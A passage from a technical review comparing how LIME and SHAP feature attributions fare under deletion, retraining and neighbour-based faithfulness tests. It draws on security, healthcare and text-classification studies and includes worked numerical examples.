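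LIME also led in a recent malware study. Adejoh, Owoh and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection*, trained a neural network on snapshots of computer memory. The network uses 52 features, such as statistics on running processes and loaded libraries, and classifies 99.97% of test snapshots correctly.

They explained 50 harmless and 50 malicious snapshots with each method, then replaced the top features with their training medians. The predicted probability of malware changed by 0.469 on average with LIME's ranking and by 0.362 with SHAP's. They don't give k for this test, but it may have been ten, since they used the top ten features to compare the two methods' lists.

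The lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.651, or about eight shared features out of ten. Identical top-k sets give identical D(k), so if k was ten, the whole gap came from the roughly two features per snapshot on which the lists differed.

The value at which both curves end is easy to work out here. Replacing all 52 features with medians turns every snapshot into the same artificial one, to which the network gives some malware probability q. If the network is almost certain about each original snapshot, the malicious ones change by about 1 − q and the harmless ones by about q. With equal numbers of each, the average absolute change at k = 52 is

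$$\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12 q=\tfrac12$$

whatever q is. LIME's features had already reached 94% of that value and SHAP's 72%. A curve can overshoot 0.5 on the way, but it has to come back. (This assumes that the study averaged absolute changes, since signed changes for the two classes would partly cancel.)

The gap of 0.107 is equivalent to about 11 of the 100 snapshots switching completely from one class to the other. This lead is substantial, but the study doesn't report the spread across snapshots or compare against removing features in random order. Adejoh and colleagues also warn against using the two numbers alone to assess fidelity, because they measure only how sensitive the network is to this kind of removal.

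The SHAP scores came from a version that uses the network's gradients, so LIME's win here may not apply to Kernel SHAP. LIME didn't bin the features, so it ranked them roughly by slope. It won even though this was a handicap in the freight study.

### Connected healthcare: a tie at k = 1, 2 and 3

*An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection in connected healthcare* (Almohammadi, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for hospital monitoring equipment. The 16,318 records combine network traffic with a patient's readings, such as pulse and temperature, and 12.5% of the records are attacks. The detector combines gradient boosted trees from five simulated sites, which share their models but not their data.

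The researchers explained 50 records predicted to be attacks and 50 predicted to be normal. They replaced the top one, two or three features with training medians and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class. Each method had its own random control.

| k | SHAP | Random control for SHAP | LIME | Random control for LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.085 | 0.382 | 0.097 |
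| 2 | 0.445 | 0.187 | 0.441 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 0.459 | 0.284 | 0.461 | 0.263 |

At k = 1, removing the top feature chosen by either LIME or SHAP lowers the probability about four times as much as removing a random feature. Almohammadi and colleagues quote a drop of 0.091 for a random feature, which is the average of the two controls.

SHAP and LIME never differ by more than 0.004. The two random controls, which differ only in which features were drawn, are 0.021 apart at k = 3, so on this evidence neither method is ahead.

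The two methods tie mostly because they pick nearly the same features. Their top three overlapped by 0.923 on average. If that figure is the share of the three features that both lists contain, the lists disagreed on about 23 features across all 100 records. At least 77 records therefore had the same top three, and so the same D(3), under both methods.

The curves also had little room to separate. The sample is again half attacks and half normal records, so the average drop with every feature replaced can't be more than 0.5, and both methods reach about 0.46 by k = 3. Replacing the top feature alone produces 83% of that drop. The detector caught every attack that altered data but only about 16% of spoofing attacks, in which an attacker poses as a legitimate device, so most of the predicted attacks were probably of one type, which makes the two methods less likely to differ.

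The methods' average lead over random removal falls quickly here, from 0.29 at k = 1 to 0.19 at k = 3. Detectors trained this way kept 12 features on average, so three chosen at random include the most important one a quarter of the time.

### A good ranking from a linear model that fits badly

LIME matched SHAP in this test even though its linear model approximated the detector poorly. The model's R², the share of the variation in the detector's outputs that it reproduces, averaged 0.332, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Its estimate for the record being explained differed from the detector's probability by 0.351 on average.

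An invented detector shows how this can happen. It outputs 1 if three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and no other input affects it. For a record that meets all three, LIME with a very wide kernel gives each condition a coefficient of 0.25 and everything else 0. This ranking is perfect, but R² is only 3/7 (about 0.43), and the linear model predicts 0.5 where the detector outputs 1. Removing any one condition lowers the output by 1, which is four times its coefficient.

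A good fit doesn't guarantee a good removal score. LIME with noise fits the linear Model C perfectly, but it still scored worse than SHAP at k = 1.

Someone who wants to know which features to look at first can therefore use LIME's list for the healthcare detector, but shouldn't read its coefficients as the size of each feature's effect. Almohammadi and colleagues recommend SHAP as the main explanation and LIME as an approximate ranking. They say they didn't test whether either helps a security analyst.

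### Driving systems: a test that retrains the model

Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah (2024), in *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*, also use the name "descriptive accuracy", but for a different test. They merge each method's scores into one ranking per model, delete the top features from the whole dataset, retrain the model and measure its accuracy. A small drop in accuracy may only mean that the retrained model switched to a correlated feature, as with the retraining tests that the kidney benchmark left out.

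Nazat and colleagues tested six kinds of model on two datasets. One of these, VeReMi, contains messages from simulated vehicles and has six features, a vehicle's position and speed in three directions. They deleted up to four features and concluded that SHAP did better because accuracy fell further. The accuracies they report at k = 4 support this less clearly. Accuracy fell to about 0.68 with SHAP's ranking and to about 0.67 with LIME's, except for the random forest, which stayed at 0.75 with LIME's. LIME was therefore very slightly ahead on most models, and SHAP was well ahead on the random forest.

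The other dataset, Sensor, has ten features that record whether a vehicle's signals look normal, such as whether it keeps to its lane. The researchers deleted up to eight of them. They write in the introduction that LIME did better on this dataset, but in the results section they describe the two methods as almost the same.

Deleting so many features leaves little room for the LIME and SHAP lists to differ. Two lists of k features out of d must share at least 2k − d, so any two lists of eight out of ten share at least six. The study is weak evidence about LIME and SHAP at any k, and it doesn't test which features the original models relied on.

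### Why lower ranks are noisier

Sampling error is more likely to change a LIME or SHAP ranking when the scores are close together. Usually, a few features have large, well-separated scores and many have small, similar ones.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a detector has six features, each with a true score half that of the one before, and sampling gives each score an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02.

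| Rank | True score | Gap to the next score | Chance that sampling reverses the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.01 | – | – |

The top two features will be the same in nearly every run, but the top five will often differ. These differences have little effect on the removal curve if the detector is additive and the attribution scores equal the features' effects. In that case, swapping the fifth and sixth features worsens the result at k = 5 by only 0.01.

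The problem is worse when the model has many inputs. If the detector also had 1,000 irrelevant inputs with a true score of 0, about 23 of them would score above 0.04 by chance. The fourth feature could then rank below 20 irrelevant inputs, and the removal curve would stay almost flat while those inputs were removed.

The security studies measured this instability by running each method several times on the same inputs and comparing the top-k sets.

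| Detector | Inputs | Copies per LIME run | k | Overlap, LIME | Overlap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected healthcare | up to 30 | 5,000 | 3 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Memory malware | 52 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.731 | 0.888 |
| VulDeePecker | 50 | 500 | 10 | 0.446 | 0.440 |
| Mimicus+ | 135 | 500 | 10 | 0.446 | 0.411 |
| Drebin+ | thousands | 500 | 10 | 0.480 | 0.257 |
| DAMD | up to 520,000 | 500 | 50 | 0.040 | 0.007 |

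SHAP scores 1.000 on the healthcare data because Almohammadi and colleagues used exact TreeSHAP with a fixed background, which involves no sampling. Overlap is lowest where k is large and there are many inputs and few copies. All three change together across these studies, so the effect of k can't be isolated from this table. The studies also measure overlap differently. The healthcare figure for LIME is a Jaccard index, while Warnecke and colleagues report the share of the k features that two runs have in common.

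Two random lists of k features, drawn from d in total, share a fraction k/d of their features on average, and at k = d any two lists are identical, so overlap doesn't simply fall as k grows. For VulDeePecker, chance alone would give an overlap of 10/50, or 0.2, so an overlap of 0.44 is only about twice the chance level.

SHAP scored higher than LIME for stability on the memory malware, 0.888 against 0.731, but the two scores reflect different sources of randomness. Adejoh and colleagues drew a new set of background snapshots for each of 20 SHAP runs, while for LIME they changed the random seed 20 times. They treat the comparison as a rough indication.

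A ranking can be more stable without being sounder. For example, a method that always listed the features alphabetically would have an overlap of 1. On the memory malware, the less stable method did better in the removal test. On VulDeePecker, LIME's top ten changed by more than half between runs, yet its area of 0.571 slightly beat that of integrated gradients, which gives the same list every time. Different runs of LIME must have found different tokens that mattered about equally.

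Sampling noise may explain part of SHAP's poor result on Drebin+, where its feature lists were much less repeatable than LIME's. It is less likely to explain LIME's 0.3 lead on Mimicus+ and VulDeePecker, where the two methods were about equally repeatable.

### Testing whether a top-k set would survive a rerun

One can test whether a ranking is settled by estimating the error in each score, instead of rerunning the method many times. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes two tests that work on scores already computed. One checks whether the top-k set is correct for a chosen k, ignoring the order within it. The other works down the list and stops at the first rank it can't confirm, which shows how much of the order is reliable. Here "correct" means that unlimited sampling would give the same answer.

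Checking a top-k set means comparing every feature in it with every feature outside it. A feature may have reached the top k through a lucky error, so the tests take into account that the researcher chose the comparisons after seeing the ranking. For the two features on either side of the cut, with scores s_k and s_{k+1} and the same standard error σ, the p-value reduces to

$$p=2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_k-s_{k+1}}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\right)$$

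where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a run produced exactly the scores in the six-feature example, p would be 0.005 at k = 2 and 0.16 at k = 3. At a 10% error rate, the tests would confirm the top two features but not the top three.

Confirming more ranks soon requires many more samples. At this error rate, the gap has to be at least 2.33 standard errors, and halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. The gap for the top five in the example is only 0.01, so confirming them would take about 22 times as many samples as the original run.

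Goldwasser and Hooker also propose methods that keep sampling until the top k features are settled. One uses a sequential test designed for repeated checking. Repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds would produce too many false confirmations, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The other method calculates how many more samples are needed to resolve the remaining pairs.

The tests assume that the errors in different scores are independent. This isn't quite true of Kernel SHAP, which estimates all its scores from the same samples. Goldwasser and Hooker found that the tests still stayed within their stated error rate and were somewhat conservative.

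Passing such a test does not show whether the ranking is sound. With enough samples, the test would confirm both x1 as LIME's top feature for Model C and x2 as SHAP's.

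## How the replacement value and unnatural inputs affect the result

Extra sampling can settle which features LIME and SHAP rank highest, but it doesn't change how replacing those features affects the input. A higher removal curve indicates a better ranking only if replacing a feature removes that feature's information and has no other effect, which is usually not the case when the columns of a table are related.

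In this invented example, the test replaces a loan applicant's features one by one with the training averages.

| k | Debt-to-income ratio | Age | Debt | Credit history | Income | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 63 | 48,000 | 40 years | 60,000 | none |
| 1 | 0.30 | 63 | 48,000 | 40 years | 60,000 | debt is 80% of income, but the ratio is 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 41 | 48,000 | 40 years | 60,000 | the same, and credit history began at age 1 |
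| 3 | 0.30 | 41 | 18,000 | 40 years | 60,000 | credit history began at age 1 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 41 | 18,000 | 15 years | 60,000 | none |
| 5 | 0.30 | 41 | 18,000 | 15 years | 60,000 | none |

The rows for k = 1 to 3 are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the training data. The bank's model still returns an estimate for them, but it was never trained to correct its estimates for rows that imply someone borrowed money as a baby. If the estimate falls at k = 2, part of the fall may come from the contradictions in the row rather than from removing the information about the ratio and the age.

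Each contradiction here is between a replaced feature and one that keeps its original value. Replacing k of d features creates k(d − k) such pairs. With five features, that gives 0, 4, 6, 6, 4 and 0 pairs as k goes from 0 to 5. The number grows until half the features are replaced, and many tests stop well before that. The freight data has 47 features, so there are 46 pairs at k = 1 and 210 at k = 5.

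If the test draws each replacement separately from the data, replaced features can also contradict each other. With five features, the number of pairs that could conflict is then 0, 4, 7, 9, 10 and 10 as k goes from 0 to 5, so it never falls. Hama and colleagues prevented replaced features from contradicting each other by copying all the replacements from one real house or collision, so their curves end at a real input.

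### Changing only the replacement value

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of replacement value matters. They used over 15 attribution methods to explain the predictions of the image classifier ResNet50 on more than 2,000 photographs. They then ran the deletion test on the explanations with each of 11 replacement values, including black, random colours, two kinds of noise, the average colour and shuffled pixels, and kept everything else the same.

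The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement value, both on ResNet50 and on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Picard and colleagues conclude that the deletion test is unreliable for comparing attribution methods and that someone could choose a replacement value to favour a particular method. Their main text doesn't list the methods tested, and the six methods in their mathematical analysis include neither LIME nor SHAP, so the experiment is evidence about the test rather than about either of them.

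The analysis does carry over to them, however. For a linear model with weights w, Picard and colleagues work out which order of removal is best:

- If the test sets features to zero, the best order sorts them by weight times value, $w_ix_i$. Integrated gradients and RISE both produce this order.
- If the test adds random noise to each feature's present value, the best order sorts them by weight alone. Vanilla gradient produces this order.

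SHAP with a background of zero ranks features by contribution, as does LIME when it switches features to zero. LIME with noise ranks them by slope. Contribution and slope give different orders in Model C, so on such a model the choice of replacement value determines which method wins.

(The second result needs a correction. Picard and colleagues use noise between 0 and 1, which raises the output when the weight is positive, although a good deletion score requires the output to fall. The result holds if the test subtracts the noise, or if all weights are positive and the test measures absolute change.)

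The insertion test gave a much more stable ranking on ResNet50, but this doesn't show that it is a better test. Insertion starts from an image made up entirely of replacement values. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from strongly off-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. The researchers think insertion mainly favours methods that make the image resemble the training data again in the fewest steps.

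They want a replacement value to remove information without producing strange images, and none of the 11 values did both. The values that lowered the network's outputs most also produced the strangest images. They propose making a separate replacement image for each network by searching for one that reduces the inputs to the network's last layer to zero, so that only that layer's bias terms affect the output.

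This image gave a better balance than the other 11 values, but that doesn't prove that the test ranks the methods correctly. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best image, and it requires access to the network's internals, which people who use LIME or Kernel SHAP often don't have. It also can't be used on a random forest, which has no last layer to set to zero.

### Removing the least important features first

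The order of removal can also reverse a ranking. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) give an example with three methods in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They filled the removed patches of a photograph with either content from a random training image or plausible content generated by a diffusion model.

| Place | Training image, most important first | Training image, least important first | Diffusion, most important first | Diffusion, least important first |
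|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Vanilla gradient | Vanilla gradient | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| 3 | Vanilla gradient | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Vanilla gradient |

Integrated gradients comes either first or last, depending on the set-up. Changing both the filling and the order restores the original ranking.

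Blücher and colleagues propose combining the two orders by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, the same score that Møller and colleagues used. A random ranking then scores zero on average with any replacement value, because reversing it gives another random ranking. Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing patches.

Picard and colleagues tried the same score with 12 methods and ten replacement values, and the ranking still changed with the replacement value. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues hadn't included the values that remove the most information. The combined score is therefore an improvement within a limited range of replacement values, but a study that uses only one value still can't rely on it.

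### When the test and the method replace features in the same way

SHAP and mask-based LIME compute their scores by replacing features, so they depend on a replacement value before the test even begins. If the test uses the same replacement values, the prediction change is

$$D(k)=v(N)-v(N\setminus T_k)$$

where T_k is the set of the top k features and v is the function from which SHAP computed its scores. If the test uses other values, it measures a different function.

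For example, suppose two analysts use exact SHAP to explain Model C, f = 3x₁ + x₂, at (0.2, 2). One uses the average, (0, 0), as the background and gets scores of 0.6 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The other uses a particular applicant at (−0.8, 1.5) and gets scores of 3 and 0.5. They then run the removal test at k = 1 with each background in turn.

| Ranking | D(1), test uses the average | D(1), test uses the other applicant |
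|---|---|---|
| SHAP with the average (x2 first) | 2 | 0.5 |
| SHAP with the other applicant (x1 first) | 0.6 | 3 |

Both analysts have correct Shapley values, and each does better on the test whose replacement values match their own background. This always happens with an additive model, unless the two backgrounds give equally good feature orders. Hama and colleagues proved that the Shapley order between two points is the best possible order when the test uses the same two points.

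Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, ran this kind of crossed experiment on text classifiers. They compared leave-one-out scores, computed by deleting each word, with input marginalization, which replaces each word with several suggestions from the language model BERT and averages the results. They then removed up to 20% of the words in ranked order, either deleting them or replacing each with BERT's first suggestion. They repeated the experiment on film reviews with suggestions from RoBERTa. The table shows the area under the probability curve, where lower is better.

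| Data and language model | Test deletes words: leave-one-out | Test deletes words: marginalization | Test fills in words: leave-one-out | Test fills in words: marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 0.424 | 0.473 | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 0.251 | 0.391 | 0.333 | 0.282 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 0.442 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.480 |

Leave-one-out outperforms marginalization whenever the test deletes words, but the ranking reverses whenever the test fills in replacements. The developers of marginalization had reported only tests that fill in replacements. Pham and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and insertion can have the same bias.

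A similar experiment on images had a less extreme result. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) compares RISE with RISE+, a version adjusted for off-distribution inputs, using the ordinary deletion test and an adjusted one. Lower scores are again better. On ResNet50, RISE+ scored 14% lower than RISE in the ordinary test (0.354 versus 0.411) and 25% lower in the adjusted one (0.192 versus 0.256). On VGG16, it scored 7% and 16% lower. RISE+ did better in both tests, so the match between method and test doesn't explain its whole advantage, but the matching test made that advantage look larger.

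Neither experiment compares LIME with SHAP, but either method can benefit when the test changes features the same way the method does. A test that fills in averages suits SHAP with an average background, and a test that adds noise suits LIME with noise. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a common test, which adds Gaussian noise to the top features and measures the change in output, is nearly interchangeable with LIME's own objective, except that it uses absolute errors instead of squared ones.

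A fairer comparison would run LIME and SHAP with two or more replacement values each and test every version with all of those values. If SHAP did better even in tests that used LIME's replacement value rather than its own, its lead couldn't be explained by sharing a replacement value with the test.

### Retraining after each removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to deal with off-distribution inputs. Like the test on driving systems, it removes features, retrains the model and measures how far accuracy falls, but it removes each example's own top-ranked features. The new model was trained on thousands of inputs with gaps, so such inputs are no longer off-distribution for it.

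Pham and colleagues used ROAR to compare leave-one-out with marginalization. They removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, either deleting them or replacing them using BERT, and trained five models for each ranking and setting. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy was 74.6% for leave-one-out and 76.2% for marginalization. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the other five were not. With six independent comparisons, there is about a one in four chance that at least one reaches the 5% level by luck, so this is weak evidence that leave-one-out is better.

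The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model instead of the one being explained. Lundberg and colleagues warned that a retrained model can switch to a feature correlated with the removed one, which makes a sound ranking look bad.

The positions of the gaps can also reveal the class. If an explanation always removes the word "great" from positive reviews and "dull" from negative ones, the gaps may fall in different places in the two classes. The retrained model can learn to predict the class from these positions, so accuracy stays high and a good ranking scores badly. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) describe this leak as a source of unfair comparisons. They also note the computation required, since each explanation method needs its own retrained model. Comparing LIME and SHAP at ten values of k with five models each would require training 100 models.

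Making removed pixels harder to detect seems to make the rankings of attribution methods more consistent. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) retrained image classifiers to compare four variants of integrated gradients. With a fixed replacement value, the variant that averages over noisy copies of the image ranked worst when the most important pixels were removed first, but best when the least important were removed first. Filling each gap from the neighbouring pixels, plus a little noise, gave the same ranking in both orders. This agreement is reassuring, but the ranking could still be wrong for the original model.

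### Training the model on inputs with gaps

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) change how the model is trained, before generating any explanations. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Because the words are removed at random, the positions of the gaps can't reveal the label, and the same model can be used to test every explanation method.

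They give the example of training BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explaining a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. The explanation depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in this training, so that output comes largely from the model's starting weights and settings. Two models trained on the same data from different starting points could give the same output for every real word and still have different explanations.

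Training on text with missing words lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to such gaps. A developer who is still building a model can accept this small loss and then explain and test the same model that people will use. An auditor who receives a finished model can't do this, because retraining would produce a different model, and a sound explanation of the new model might not be true of the original.

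F-Fidelity, the method proposed by Zheng and colleagues, has the same limitation but costs less than ROAR. It works as follows.

1. Make a copy of the finished model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input.
2. Take the top k features of an explanation and remove a random selection of them from the input.
3. Limit the number removed to the share used in step 1, so that the copy never gets an input with more missing than it has seen in training.
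4. Measure how often the copy's predictions become wrong, and average over many random selections.

If an input has 100 features and the limit is 10%, the test removes at most ten features, even when k is 40.

Zheng and colleagues checked their test, F-Fidelity, on explanations they had made gradually worse with random changes, so they knew the correct order in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests on images, time series and text. The ordinary test sometimes gave completely random explanations higher scores than ones that matched the known answer. But detecting damage to one method's explanations may be easier than choosing between LIME and SHAP, whose explanations can differ even when both are reasonable.

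Zheng and colleagues also show that scores depend on the size of the explanation, the number of features it marks as important. Suppose an additive model relies on ten of its 100 features, each worth 0.05, and the ranking puts those ten first. The table compares the ordinary test with one that removes only five features chosen at random from the top k.

| k | Change, all top k removed | Average change, five of the top k removed |
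|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The ranking is the same in every row, so comparing LIME at k = 10 with SHAP at k = 20 would be meaningless in the second test. The flat stretch from 5 to 10 is also informative because it ends at the true number of important features. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this for features that fall into distinct levels of importance. Real models rarely have such clear levels, so the flat stretches may be hard to see.

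### Filling gaps with a language model

A language model can fill a gap in a text with a plausible word, which keeps the sentence grammatical without retraining. This is appealing for LIME because the altered copies it normally uses are missing half their words on average. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill these gaps. The resulting explanations did consistently better in several retraining tests but did not match the words people highlighted any better.

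Filling in removed words with BERT works badly when the words are predictable. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98 when the word is removed. The replacement is usually the original word, so the prediction doesn't change, however much the classifier relies on that word. Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer three times, and marginalization still gave such words scores near zero. Those scores reflected BERT's guesses more than the classifier's behaviour. In their removal tests, BERT restored a whole sentence in at most 1% of cases, so the problem mostly affects individual words and fixed phrases.

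Picard and colleagues raise the same objection for images, using the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow. If an explanation correctly marks the snow, the test removes it, and an image generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The prediction stays the same, so the correct explanation fails the test. If another explanation wrongly marks the animal, the generator may replace the animal with snow too, which adds to the evidence for "wolf".

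A realistic replacement can therefore preserve the information it was supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement shouldn't depend on the image, but such a replacement is more likely to clash with the rest of the image.

### Using only real rows

AXE, a test by Rawal and colleagues, uses only real, unaltered data. It measures how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output. For each row, it finds the most similar rows, comparing only the k features that the explanation ranks highest. The explanation scores well if the model gave most of these neighbours the same prediction as the original row.

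In one example, LIME and SHAP were used to explain a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. With the top four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, equivalent to all five neighbours sharing the patient's prediction, and LIME scored 0.6, equivalent to three of the five. A single patient is weak evidence of how the two methods compare in general.

Stronger evidence for AXE comes from models built to deceive LIME and SHAP. An earlier attack produced models that use a protected feature, such as race or sex, to make predictions about real people, but use a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The two methods then report the harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from credit and crime data and compared explanations that named the protected feature with explanations that named a harmless one.

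AXE identified the correct explanation for all ten models. The test that adds noise to the top feature failed on three, and a companion test that adds noise to the unimportant features failed on seven. These failures matter to anyone auditing a company that wants to hide discrimination. But the models were designed to behave very differently on real and artificial inputs, so the tests would probably fail much less often on ordinary models.

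Like imputation in the kidney benchmark, AXE can reward an explanation for naming a feature the model ignores. If people in the same postcode have similar incomes, for example, the postcode predicts the decisions of a model that uses only income.

The reverse can also happen. If a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two equally common, independent conditions holds, neither condition alone helps predict the output. At k = 1, AXE would therefore score both as useless, although changing either one always changes the prediction. At large k, the nearest rows may not be similar enough to be informative, because few people resemble each other on 40 features at once.

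### The case for the plain test

The plain test has one advantage over ROAR and F-Fidelity: it runs the original model. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this before criticizing the test. When someone replaces a feature and the prediction falls, the replacement caused the fall, because nothing else changed. A model trained on such altered inputs might have behaved differently, but it would have been a different model.

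Whether that behaviour matters depends on what the explanation is for. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that tests of soundness disagree partly because the general idea of soundness leaves choices open, including which inputs to compare. They think people should justify these choices by the setting. In the United States, for example, lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. A lender may find it easier to justify replacing features with an accepted applicant's values than with zeros, because this shows what separated a refusal from an acceptance. An engineer checking how the model handles missing data might prefer zeros.

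The random-order control also helps, because its inputs are altered too. Blücher and colleagues use the random curve to judge the replacement method. If the probability of the original class collapses after a few random patches are removed, the network handles that replacement badly. The area under this curve had an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) of 0.188 between replacement methods, compared with 0.074 between numbers of patches, 0.055 between models and 0.037 between patch shapes.

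A replacement value that works well for one model can be a poor choice for another. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50 that were trained differently. The standard version did badly when grey patches covered much of the image, while the other, whose training included heavily altered images, often still recognized the object.

Removal in random order shares only part of this distortion, however, because the amount depends on which features are removed. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes this problem for images. Random removal leaves isolated pixels scattered across the image, which itself lowers the prediction, whereas an attribution method tends to remove connected regions. The random curve can therefore fall quickly for a reason that has little to do with the pixels' importance, making a good method's lead over random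 order look too small.

The control is even less useful for choosing between LIME and SHAP, because subtracting the same random score from both doesn't change the gap between them. Suppose that, for the applicant at the start of this section, LIME's top two features are the debt-to-income ratio and the debt, and SHAP's are the ratio and the age. Removing LIME's two features leaves a consistent row, and the estimate falls by 0.20 because of the lost information. Removing SHAP's two features lowers the estimate by 0.27, of which 0.12 comes from lost information and 0.15 from the two contradictions in the altered row. If removing two random features lowers the estimate by 0.10, LIME beats random order by 0.10 and SHAP beats it by 0.17. SHAP leads by 0.07 with or without the control, although its top two features carry less information.
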